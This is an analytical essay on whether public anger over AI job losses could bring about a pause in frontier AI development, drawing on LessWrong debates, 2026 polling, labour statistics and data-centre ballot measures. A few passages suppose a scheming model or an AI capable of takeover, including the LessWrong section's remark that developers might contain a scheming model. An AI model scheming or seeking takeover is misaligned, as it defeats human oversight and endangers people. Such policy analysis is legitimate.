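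Germany's decision was far more expensive. Nuclear plants supplied more than a fifth of its electricity, and the government eventually agreed to pay their owners about €2.4 billion in compensation. But Germany had a policy ready, because a 2002 law had scheduled the end of nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the tsunami struck Fukushima on 11 March 2011. Merkel suspended the extension three days later and soon ordered the oldest reactors offline. On 30 June parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the final closures by a few months.

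Four companies ran the reactors, the state licensed every one, and nobody could hide a reactor or move it abroad. Coal, gas, wind and imported power could replace the reactors' output. Frontier AI is similar in some ways. A handful of companies lead the field, their largest data centres are hard to conceal, and customers could keep using existing models during a pause. But investors who had paid for the next model would have no substitute.

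The largest difference is that Germany could act alone. Closing its reactors removed the risk of an accident at those reactors, whatever other countries did, and France gained no power over Germany by keeping its reactors open. A country that paused frontier AI by itself would still be exposed to the risks of models built elsewhere, and its government would worry about what a rival might do with them.

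## The case that a pause driven by public anger would come too late or go wrong

Layoffs or an accident could produce a pause that does little good, or even some harm. Some critics think that by the time voters are angry enough to demand a halt, AI will be so close to improving itself that a limit on training compute will soon stop working. Others expect an angry coalition to pass a badly designed halt, which could wreck investment in AI or give China the lead.

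### A pause that better algorithms would defeat

The technical argument comes from an exchange on LessWrong, apparently from around the end of 2024. In *yams's shortform*, a pseudonymous user, yams, asked people to stop citing compute overhang as a reason not to pause. Another commenter answered that overhang might still matter if AI destroyed a huge number of jobs and a government responded by limiting the compute companies may use for training, but left research on algorithms legal. In this scenario, the AI that replaced the workers is only just too weak to take over the world. Companies that can't use more compute then have a strong incentive to look for methods that need less, and even a small efficiency gain might let them build a model capable of takeover within the limit.

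For example, suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁸ operations to train when the pause begins, and the law forbids training runs above 10²⁷. If training methods became ten times more efficient, developers could train that model within the legal limit. With a hundredfold improvement, the figure yams used, training it would take only a tenth of the limit.

yams replied that anyone who raises this as a general objection to pausing has to believe four things. The table lists them with invented probabilities, since neither side gave any. Each figure assumes that the premises in the rows above it are true.

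| Premise | Someone the argument worries | Someone who doubts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pause comes only in response to unemployment | 70% | 30% |
| AI that causes so much unemployment is close to automating AI research | 70% | 30% |
| The pause lasts long enough for the compute stock to grow | 50% | 50% |
| The pause is too short for safety work to succeed before better algorithms defeat it | 50% | 50% |
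| All four | about 12% | about 2% |

The worried person's result is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.12. This illustrates yams's main point, that someone can find every premise at least as likely as not and still doubt the conclusion. The other commenter partly agreed, and thought the claims about unemployment and AI research were pretty likely, but was much less confident about the two claims about the length of the pause.

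The result depends heavily on the question, though. If a government is already about to pause because of layoffs, the trigger is known. The commenter's scenario also doesn't require new chips, because companies could run better algorithms on the ones they have. Without the premises about the trigger and new chips, the worried person's figure rises to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The argument is a weak reason to oppose pauses in general, but a good reason to check the terms of one that a government adopts in response to unemployment.

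The two disagreed about whether only unemployment could cause a pause. yams thought a warning shot or an AI equivalent of *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 film about climate change, might make a pause popular. The commenter replied that the film had mattered much less than cheaper renewable energy and had made the issue a little more partisan. The commenter also doubted that a warning shot would be the right size, and thought developers had a reasonable chance of containing a scheming model before it did anything dramatic.

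They also disagreed about how far an AI that takes jobs is from one that can automate AI research. yams saw a wide gap, and claimed that technology at the level of GPT-4 could already automate more than 30% of human labour in rich countries if the economics improved, yet GPT-4 had not set off an explosion in AI capabilities. yams argued that companies hadn't automated this work because they would have needed engineers on $200,000 a year to replace call centre workers on $30,000. The commenter thought GPT-4 was too unreliable to automate that much labour and put the share at 1% at most.

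GPT-4 is long out of date, and both figures were guesses. But an employer can't dismiss a worker because a model can usually do the job. The commenter expected models to become reliable enough at the same time as they gained abilities that speed up AI research, which most people would never notice. In that case, AI companies might fully automate their research before mass layoffs began, and a pause that depended on layoffs would come too late whatever its terms. yams distrusted predictions that one ability will certainly arrive by the time another does, because nobody has a good record of making them.

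yams's most useful reply was that the outcome depends on the terms of the pause. The scenario assumes that the law limits compute and leaves algorithms alone, but a law could also restrict research on algorithms, or at least the compute that companies spend on it. The difference can be large. Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training by six weeks while research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, according to a model that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, describes, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. In the same model, a rule that companies must wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research postpones the full automation of that research by about two months.

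A law could also prevent dangerous growth in the compute stock. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause during which factories would make only "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. Nautilus interviewed two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Under the plan, the supply of chips could grow during the pause without adding much to anyone's ability to train a frontier model. The training chips already installed would remain, as would the incentive to use them better.

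yams also asked why things would go any better without a pause. The same nearly autonomous AI would exist, the same researchers would be improving its algorithms, and no law would limit their compute. Someone who prefers that world must expect it to go well when several developers have very powerful AI at once, or expect one of them to build a safe AI in time to protect everyone from the others. yams thought that few people who worry about safety believe either. A pause that fails after two years has still delayed the danger by up to two years, unless it makes the eventual outcome worse. It could do that through compute overhang, or by moving development to people who take less care.

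### Leicht's case against moratoria

The second possibility is central to the political argument. Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. The piece appeared in March 2026, a week after Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data centre bill.

Leicht doubts that Congress would pass a pause. The idea appeals to populists on the left and right, but it repels the moderates whose votes decide most legislation. Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley have agreed before, for example on capping credit card interest rates, but achieved little. Leicht thinks such coalitions rarely reach the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. Condemning a pause is also an easy way for moderates who want to regulate AI to show that they aren't hostile to technology.

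A crisis might still unite enough people angry about jobs, inequality, the environment and technology companies to pass a law. Leicht thinks this coalition would write the wrong one. Safety advocates would be among its weakest members, so they would lose whenever their aims conflicted with those of other members. Congress might restrict the sale of AI but not its development inside companies, or halt construction at home without controlling chip exports. Politicians would also want a victory before the presidential primaries, and a treaty would take much longer. Leicht expects them to pass the domestic halt and promise the rest later.

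Leicht believes a partial pause would be worse than none, whereas partial climate measures still cut some emissions. He expects that money, chips and researchers would regroup in a country where American voters have no say. A treaty would have to prevent this everywhere, since a single country that refused to sign could become a haven for AI development. He also thinks the present situation is unusually fortunate, because several private companies share the lead, democracies control most of the supply chain, and frontier models need data centres too large to hide. An industry that restarted after a pause might have none of these advantages.

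Campaigners often answer that a radical demand makes moderate ones look reasonable, which political scientists call the radical flank effect. Leicht replies that this works only if there are moderates who share the radicals' goal, and that he couldn't find any. Within hours of the bill's introduction, the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman were attacking its whole premise, using phrases such as "China First". Leicht would rather start with transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, then build a market for independent audits, and use what the auditors find to design narrow interventions.

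Recent events have weakened part of this argument. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, in September the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became national news, Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and the heads of several AI companies supported a slowdown. Pacing looks a lot like the gentler pause that Leicht said nobody was proposing. The campaign for a moratorium may have contributed little to this shift, since Amodei attributed his change of mind to the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of recursive self-improvement.

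Some politicians have also moved closer to what safety advocates want. By September Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who work on it. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Both demands concern AI development, not just buildings or jobs. They suggest that a coalition that starts with ordinary grievances can come to care about catastrophe, which Leicht thought unlikely.

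Leicht's doubts about Congress have held up better. Congress has passed none of the several proposals before it to slow frontier AI. Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* lists Bill Gates, Sanders, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and the pope among those who want tighter limits on AI, but people can want tighter limits and still oppose a pause.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies most directly to the fear of bad regulation. Grace thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules will often slow AI down by accident, which is fine for someone who wants it slower. Grace also rejects the idea that the public is too unpredictable and dangerous to rouse.

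This works only if a slowdown in America slows AI overall, and Leicht thinks it would just move the work elsewhere. But his own account of the supply chain counts against a quick move. If democracies control most of the important steps in making AI chips, a rival country could not easily replace the American industry within a year or two, though it might over ten years. So Leicht's objection is strongest against a long pause that one country adopts alone.

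### Whether a pause would end the investment boom for good

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) disputes most advocates' assumption that society could restart AI development when it wanted to. The pseudonymous essay, posted on LessWrong on 30 November, attributes AI progress to rapidly growing investment and to chips that get steadily cheaper for the same performance. Investment matters more in the short run, and it depends on momentum. Investors put money in because they expect rapid progress, and their money pays for that progress. If a pause broke this cycle, wolajacy expects an AI winter, a long period with little funding or interest.

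wolajacy's evidence that markets scare easily is the recent crisis at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and the board reinstated him 11 days later, by which time the company's shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, according to The National's *LLMs are so last year* (2026). A legal ban on the industry's main activity would presumably frighten investors more than one man's resignation.

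For wolajacy this would be a catastrophe, because never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting even a moderate existential risk. Matthew Barnett raised a similar worry in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), pointing out that nobody knows whether governments will ever lift their bans on human cloning and germline editing. The signatories of the 2023 open letter had cited the same restrictions as encouraging precedents.

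Grace finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development would never restart after a pause. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence would be as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it forever.

Falling chip prices support Grace's view. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, a training run that costs $1 billion before a ten-year pause would cost about $31 million after it. A company could then repeat the last run before the pause without an investment boom, and would need one only to go much further. Chip makers might not improve their products that fast without AI customers, but the inference-only plan would give them customers throughout the pause. Fithian and Holliday argue that the plan would not crash the American economy.

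The boom may also end without a pause. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) blames the fall in AI shares on unsustainable spending on chips and data centres, much of it by companies that finance each other. Cahn, a startup investor, still sees AI capabilities rising quickly. A column in the Indian Express, *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don't grieve just yet*, compares AI infrastructure to the fibre-optic cables that firms laid during the dot-com boom, which later made internet access cheap. Chips become obsolete much sooner than cables, so the comparison fits the data centres' buildings and power connections better than their chips.

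Critics can warn that a pause would cause either an AI winter or a compute overhang, but a single pause could not fully cause both. If a pause destroys investment, companies will buy few new chips and the compute stock will hardly grow. If companies keep buying chips because they expect the pause to end, investment has survived.

### Whether a pause would give China the lead

Chinese models have stayed only a few months behind the leading American ones, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026). If only the United States paused, it could lose its lead within months. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason, writing that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. The worry dates back to at least 2023, when the essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* drew the objection that a national pause was only a stopgap until a global one. Its author replied that calling a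 pause a stopgap doesn't make a global pause follow.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws the opposite conclusion from the same small lead. He believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far more time than an American lead of a few months allows. The United States therefore needs an agreement with China whether or not it pauses first. Lifland wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

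The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to demands that safety-minded companies and countries stop regardless of what others do. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's argument that a global pause probably won't happen and that, without one, humanity's chances depend on careful developers still being at the frontier. Mowshowitz replies that anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

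Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, offers a more practical answer. A company could stop training frontier models, move its researchers to safety and product work, and start again if its rivals did not follow. It would lose some time but keep its staff and customers. Deciding when the attempt had failed would be difficult. Irving acknowledges that conditional promises require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which they seldom do. The United States would have the same problem in judging whether China was negotiating in good faith or using the time to catch up.

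These replies make a good case for a short pause by a government or company that can reverse it, but public anger might not produce a pause that is short or easy to reverse. If talks with China broke down, voters who had lost their jobs to AI would have little reason to accept an end to the pause, and a president who wanted to end it might need a new vote in Congress. Lifland's plan would be safer if the original law set an expiry date or let the president lift the pause if negotiations failed, but either clause would also give AI companies something to lobby for from the first day.

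## How far job losses have turned voters towards a halt

Hall expects a backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. The official US rate has so far fallen instead, from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. At the end of 2026, new claims for unemployment benefit had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, and there was slightly more than one vacancy for every unemployed person.

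The job market is somewhat weaker than the low unemployment rate suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November and 178,000 people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Official figures count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so the rate falls when a discouraged jobseeker gives up. Retirements and President Trump's immigration crackdown have also shrunk the workforce. As a result, the economy needs between zero and 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024. It added an average of 70,000 a month in 2026. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics expects about 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027, partly because companies will use AI for work that people used to do. Unemployment would probably not rise much at that pace.

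### The missing white-collar jobs

Any effect of AI is more likely to show up in hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that retrains workers, published an estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if their 2005–2019 growth had continued (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). There are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with the 33.4 million or so that the earlier trend would have produced. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think companies mostly stopped hiring and laid off few people.

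This method measures a gap but doesn't identify its cause. The 1.5 million includes the effects of anything that changed after 2019, and the researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of it. Their analysis of job advertisements comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. But that average includes the hiring spree of 2021 and 2022. If the industries that now use AI most also hired the most juniors then, their entry-level postings would have fallen back anyway.

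RAISE US is not neutral either. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation support it, and it aims to raise $1 billion for retraining, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *ABD'de yapay zeka kaynaklı istihdam kaybı rekor seviyeye ulaştı*. It's hard to know which way this would bias the estimate. A retraining charity has a reason to find many displaced workers, but its funders would gain little from public panic about AI and jobs.

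In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) tried harder to separate the effects of AI from other causes. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, used Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude to sort 321 occupations by how much AI is used in them. They then compared changes in pay and employment after 2023 in the occupations that use AI heavily with changes in the others. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out shocks that affect every occupation equally, such as a general slowdown.

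The study detected no effect on employment up to 2025, but real wage growth fell by 6.7% in the occupations most exposed to AI. The estimated loss is $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. It fell mainly on low earners, with no significant effect on top earners. Interest rates don't affect all occupations equally, which weakens the study's design, and its data end before the much stronger models of 2026. Still, employment did not lag in the occupations where people use AI most, which is evidence against AI having caused most of the white-collar shortfall.

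Even if AI caused the entire shortfall and every missing job left one person unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 0.9 percentage points higher, which is less than half of Hall's threshold. This estimate uses a workforce of roughly 173 million, calculated from the vacancy figures.

Slow hiring and slow pay rises also make poor political triggers, because their link to AI is hard to see. A clerk who is made redundant on the day the company installs an AI agent can see the link, but a graduate who sends 200 applications and hears nothing can't tell whether AI, interest rates or bad luck is responsible. A warehouse worker whose pay rises a little less than it otherwise would may never notice. The labour market of 2026 fits Sterri and Skjelbred's account of how a workers' movement can fail to form.

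### Worry about jobs and support for regulation

People worry about AI and jobs far more than one would expect from the employment data. Gallup found that 27% of workers worried technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). More people worry when asked about their whole household. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,531 adults between 3 and 8 June and found that 53% feared AI could put them or someone they live with out of work (Reuters, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 84% of 3,526 registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers (CNA, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*).

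These polls asked different people different questions, so they don't form a trend. But their results differ enough to suggest that many people expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own. Hall cites research on how people judge the economy by what happens to those around them, so this expectation may matter more than it seems.

In the October poll, 60% saw illegal immigration as a threat to American workers, well below the figure for AI, while 74% named competition from foreign workers and 73% named large corporations. Voters may have become readier to blame the technology itself since Magistro's 2023 survey, in which Republicans favoured immigration restrictions, although these poll figures measure perceived threats rather than preferred remedies.

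Support for regulation is broad, and was before the AI incidents of summer 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the October poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August survey that asked people to choose between two approaches; 59% chose strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25% chose minimal regulation to promote innovation.

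Yet many kinds of regulation would not halt AI development. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, but a company could obey such a rule and train models as fast as before. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect the workforce as AI develops. A government could do this through retraining, wage insurance or a ban on AI in certain jobs.

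### Slowing AI and stopping it

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. But the share who want it to slow down depends a good deal on the question pollsters ask, and the share who want a halt depends on it even more.

Several polls between December 2025 and October 2026 covered the speed of AI development. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports the earliest, a Fox News survey of registered voters. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) is based on a survey from 17–23 February. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults from 17–20 September. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll from the same month by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters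 about the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced.

| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Pew, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, or not sure | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
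| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing AI development would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | More important to develop AI safely and responsibly, or to stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% safely, 23% ahead |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
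| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |

The two September questions from Reuters and Ipsos are the most useful pair, because the same people answered both. At least 18% put safety ahead of the race but did not call slowing down a good thing. They may believe companies can be careful without losing time. The Fox News question is an even less reliable measure of support for slowing down, since few people will choose against "careful".

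Pew's 63% in February and AP-NORC's 64% in October can't establish a trend in either direction, because Pew let people say they weren't sure. Among those in Pew's survey who gave a view, 75% thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Reuters/Ipsos polls allow a better comparison. In October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

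Two polls from September seem to contradict each other on a halt. Data for Progress found 68% in favour of a bill that would pause advanced AI, including 63% of Republicans. But very few of the 2,051 adults whom CBS News and YouGov interviewed on 16–18 September wanted AI stopped completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China.

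The wording explains much of the difference. People who hear that AI might be "stopped completely" may imagine losing the chatbot they use at work. The bill would halt only advanced development, and only until a new federal regulator had set rules. The Data for Progress question also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so voters who cared only about the ban had to accept or reject both. Because the bill is much closer to what campaigners mean by a pause, 68% is the better figure for support in principle. But it probably overstates how many people would still support a pause after six months of hearing opponents' arguments about China.

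CBS News found that concern about AI taking jobs was especially common among people who wanted the government to restrict AI, and that people who expected job losses were more pessimistic about AI in other ways. Fear for jobs may lead people to want limits, but the correlation could also arise because people who dislike AI believe bad forecasts about it in general.

### Whether the issue decides votes

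Gallup reported that voters cared most about the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran before the midterm elections of 3 November (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Concern about the economy could include concern about AI's effect on jobs. But the cost of living was the economic complaint that contributed most visibly to the Republicans' defeat, and a pause in frontier AI would not lower grocery prices.

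The share of Americans who called unemployment a very big problem for the country rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). About twice as many, 73%, said the same of healthcare costs. Most of the increase in concern about unemployment came from Democrats, whose figure rose from 27% to 45%, while Republicans' rose from 21% to 25%. If people had been reacting mainly to AI in their own workplaces, concern should have risen by more similar amounts in both parties. Some Democrats were probably expressing their opinion of the economy under a Republican president.

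About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. A voter who wanted a pause above all else would often have struggled to tell which candidate to support. A politician could also see an opportunity in these figures, because no rival had yet claimed the issue.

Feelings about AI are growing stronger, which may matter more than the level of support for any policy, because in most political fights a small group with strong feelings beats a larger one that is mildly interested. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers. Nearly all the strong feelings are negative. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely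 good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

The same poll suggests what those people fear. About 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, compared with 33% for human extinction. More people, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. Half of Americans said AI was good for them personally. They could still support a pause but would be wary of anything that sounded like a ban on AI.

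### What people demanded after earlier waves of automation

Political scientists have some evidence from industrial robots about what workers do once automation actually hurts their jobs or pay, which polls can't show. Most of it suggests that automation doesn't lead to demands to stop the technology.

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to automation from the occupation that person would probably have had before robots spread, how easily machines could do that work, and how fast the country was installing robots. They did not rely on current jobs because a factory worker who lost a job to a robot and became a security guard would look safe from automation. People with higher exposure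 were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes such as nativism.

Robots may also have influenced an American presidential election. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in areas where factories had adopted more robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot use had not grown in the years before the election. Trump had promised those voters tariffs and a border wall, and had not proposed any limit on robots.

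Workers threatened by automation may have blamed trade and immigration instead. *Misattributed Blame?* (Wu 2022) used a national survey from the 2016 election and found that Americans in jobs at high risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and to want less immigration. If they had misunderstood the threat, correcting them might have changed their demands. *No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang 2022) tested this in three experiments that told American workers how automation had affected jobs and was likely to affect them in future. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade.

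That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that awareness alone will lead to political action. In the survey by Gallego and colleagues, however, questions about technology at work made Spaniards keener to slow its adoption. One possible reason for the difference is that respondents were given slower adoption as an option, since people can't easily demand a policy that nobody has proposed to them.

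Voters may respond differently to AI than they did to industrial robots. Robots replaced factory workers in particular towns, whereas AI threatens office workers across the country, many of whom have degrees and know how to campaign. Voters in 2026 also already know that technology threatens jobs, without being told so in an experiment. And several politicians now propose to halt AI development, so angry workers can vote for a halt. But there is still very little direct evidence that people who lose work to AI want to stop the next model from being built.

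### The midterm elections

AI was a new issue in the 2026 campaign. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Some candidates from both parties called for a pause, but they usually meant one in building data centres. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

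Money from the AI industry went to opposing sides. The best-known industry group, Leading the Future, opposed candidates who wanted strict state laws on AI. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in November, the publication Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly overall and pro-safety groups had done well.

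Politicians may draw a lesson from these results whether or not it is the right one. A campaign group can build an impressive record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. In a year when Democrats did well nearly everywhere, a group that supported more Democrats would look successful even if its advertisements changed no votes. The results are stronger evidence that AI companies can't easily punish politicians who want to regulate them, so members of Congress who feared tens of millions of dollars in hostile advertising now have less reason to.

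Transformer also concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the Gallup results. A voter worried about AI, prices and the war could vote Democratic for any of the three reasons. Most of the Democrats who won never asked for a pause in frontier development, so they can't claim a mandate for one.

The election could still bring a pause closer by changing who sets the agenda. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda from January 2027, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation has become much more likely. But Trump, who rejects a slowdown, can veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. Worried voters have so far made hearings and new safety rules more likely. A legal halt before 2029 would need either the president to change his mind or a much larger revolt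 among Republicans. Republican voters are the least likely to think AI is moving too fast, with about half saying so, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats.

### How China weighs jobs against AI

A pause that began with American workers would be more likely to last if Chinese workers wanted one too. They can't vote the Communist Party out or form independent unions, but officials fear that large numbers of unemployed people will protest. In August 2025 the official jobless rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9%, and more than 12 million graduates were entering the labour market that year.

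China's government has responded by promoting AI and trying to manage its effect on jobs. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out an "AI Plus" plan to have more than 70% of the economy's key areas using AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The council also told officials to assess the risk to employment and steer innovation towards uses that create jobs, but it did not propose slowing development of the models themselves.

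When Chinese workers have objected to automation, they have mostly asked for limits on its use. In 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan called on the city to restrict Baidu's driverless taxis, complaining that they were taking drivers' livelihoods. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised the case of a man who had collected map data until his employer automated the work and dismissed him. The arbitrators ruled for him, reasoning that his employer had chosen to adopt AI and so could not treat the change as an unforeseeable event that allowed it to end his contract.

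Rulings like this slow the replacement of workers and make employers bear more of the cost. They let the government calm people without giving up the race with America, while leaving Baidu and its competitors free to train stronger models. If Chinese unemployment rose sharply, the government would probably extend such protections before it considered a halt. Those protections would make it harder to build the worldwide movement that Sterri and Skjelbred hope for.

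## What public opposition to data centres has stopped

Opponents of data centres have won hundreds of halts, whereas American workers' fear of AI has not yet led to any. Most of these halts are local, and nearly all concern buildings that don't exist yet.

### The ballot measures of 3 November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The states were California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. Ohio voters approved 21 restrictions, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for certain industrial projects.

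Most of the measures that passed restricted data centres rather than banning them outright, though some headlines called the results bans. The most common measure was a cap on electricity demand, usually 25 megawatts, which allows an ordinary data centre but not the huge campuses that AI companies want. Some measures last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six places that voted for an outright ban on construction. One measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it.

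Opponents complained most about their utility bills, followed by water use, air pollution and noise. An organiser in northern Florida said that bills and data centres came up almost every time his group knocked on doors, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Capital B traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups fought pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

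IAPP's *A view from DC* (2026) reports that the share of adults who told Annenberg they opposed data centres in their area rose from 49% in spring to 61% in summer. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That poll and Transformer's judgement that AI decided few races could both be right, because a lifelong Democrat can call data centres a major factor and still vote Democratic.

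### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 25 March. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine Democratic cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The bill is much stricter than the state and local measures. The Senate text would stop all building and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under construction. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense server racks or liquid cooling that AI chips typically need. It also counts server racks as part of the data centre, so the ban on upgrading could stop companies replacing old chips with new ones, though it does not define "upgrading".

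The moratorium has no end date. To lift it under the bill's terms, Congress would have to pass laws that:

- make the federal government approve AI products before their release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the wealth it creates with the public;
- ensure that new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, create union jobs and go only where the affected communities agree.

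One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, fairly calls this an open-ended ban in practice. Congress could repeal the moratorium with an ordinary law at any time, but construction would stay halted if it did nothing.

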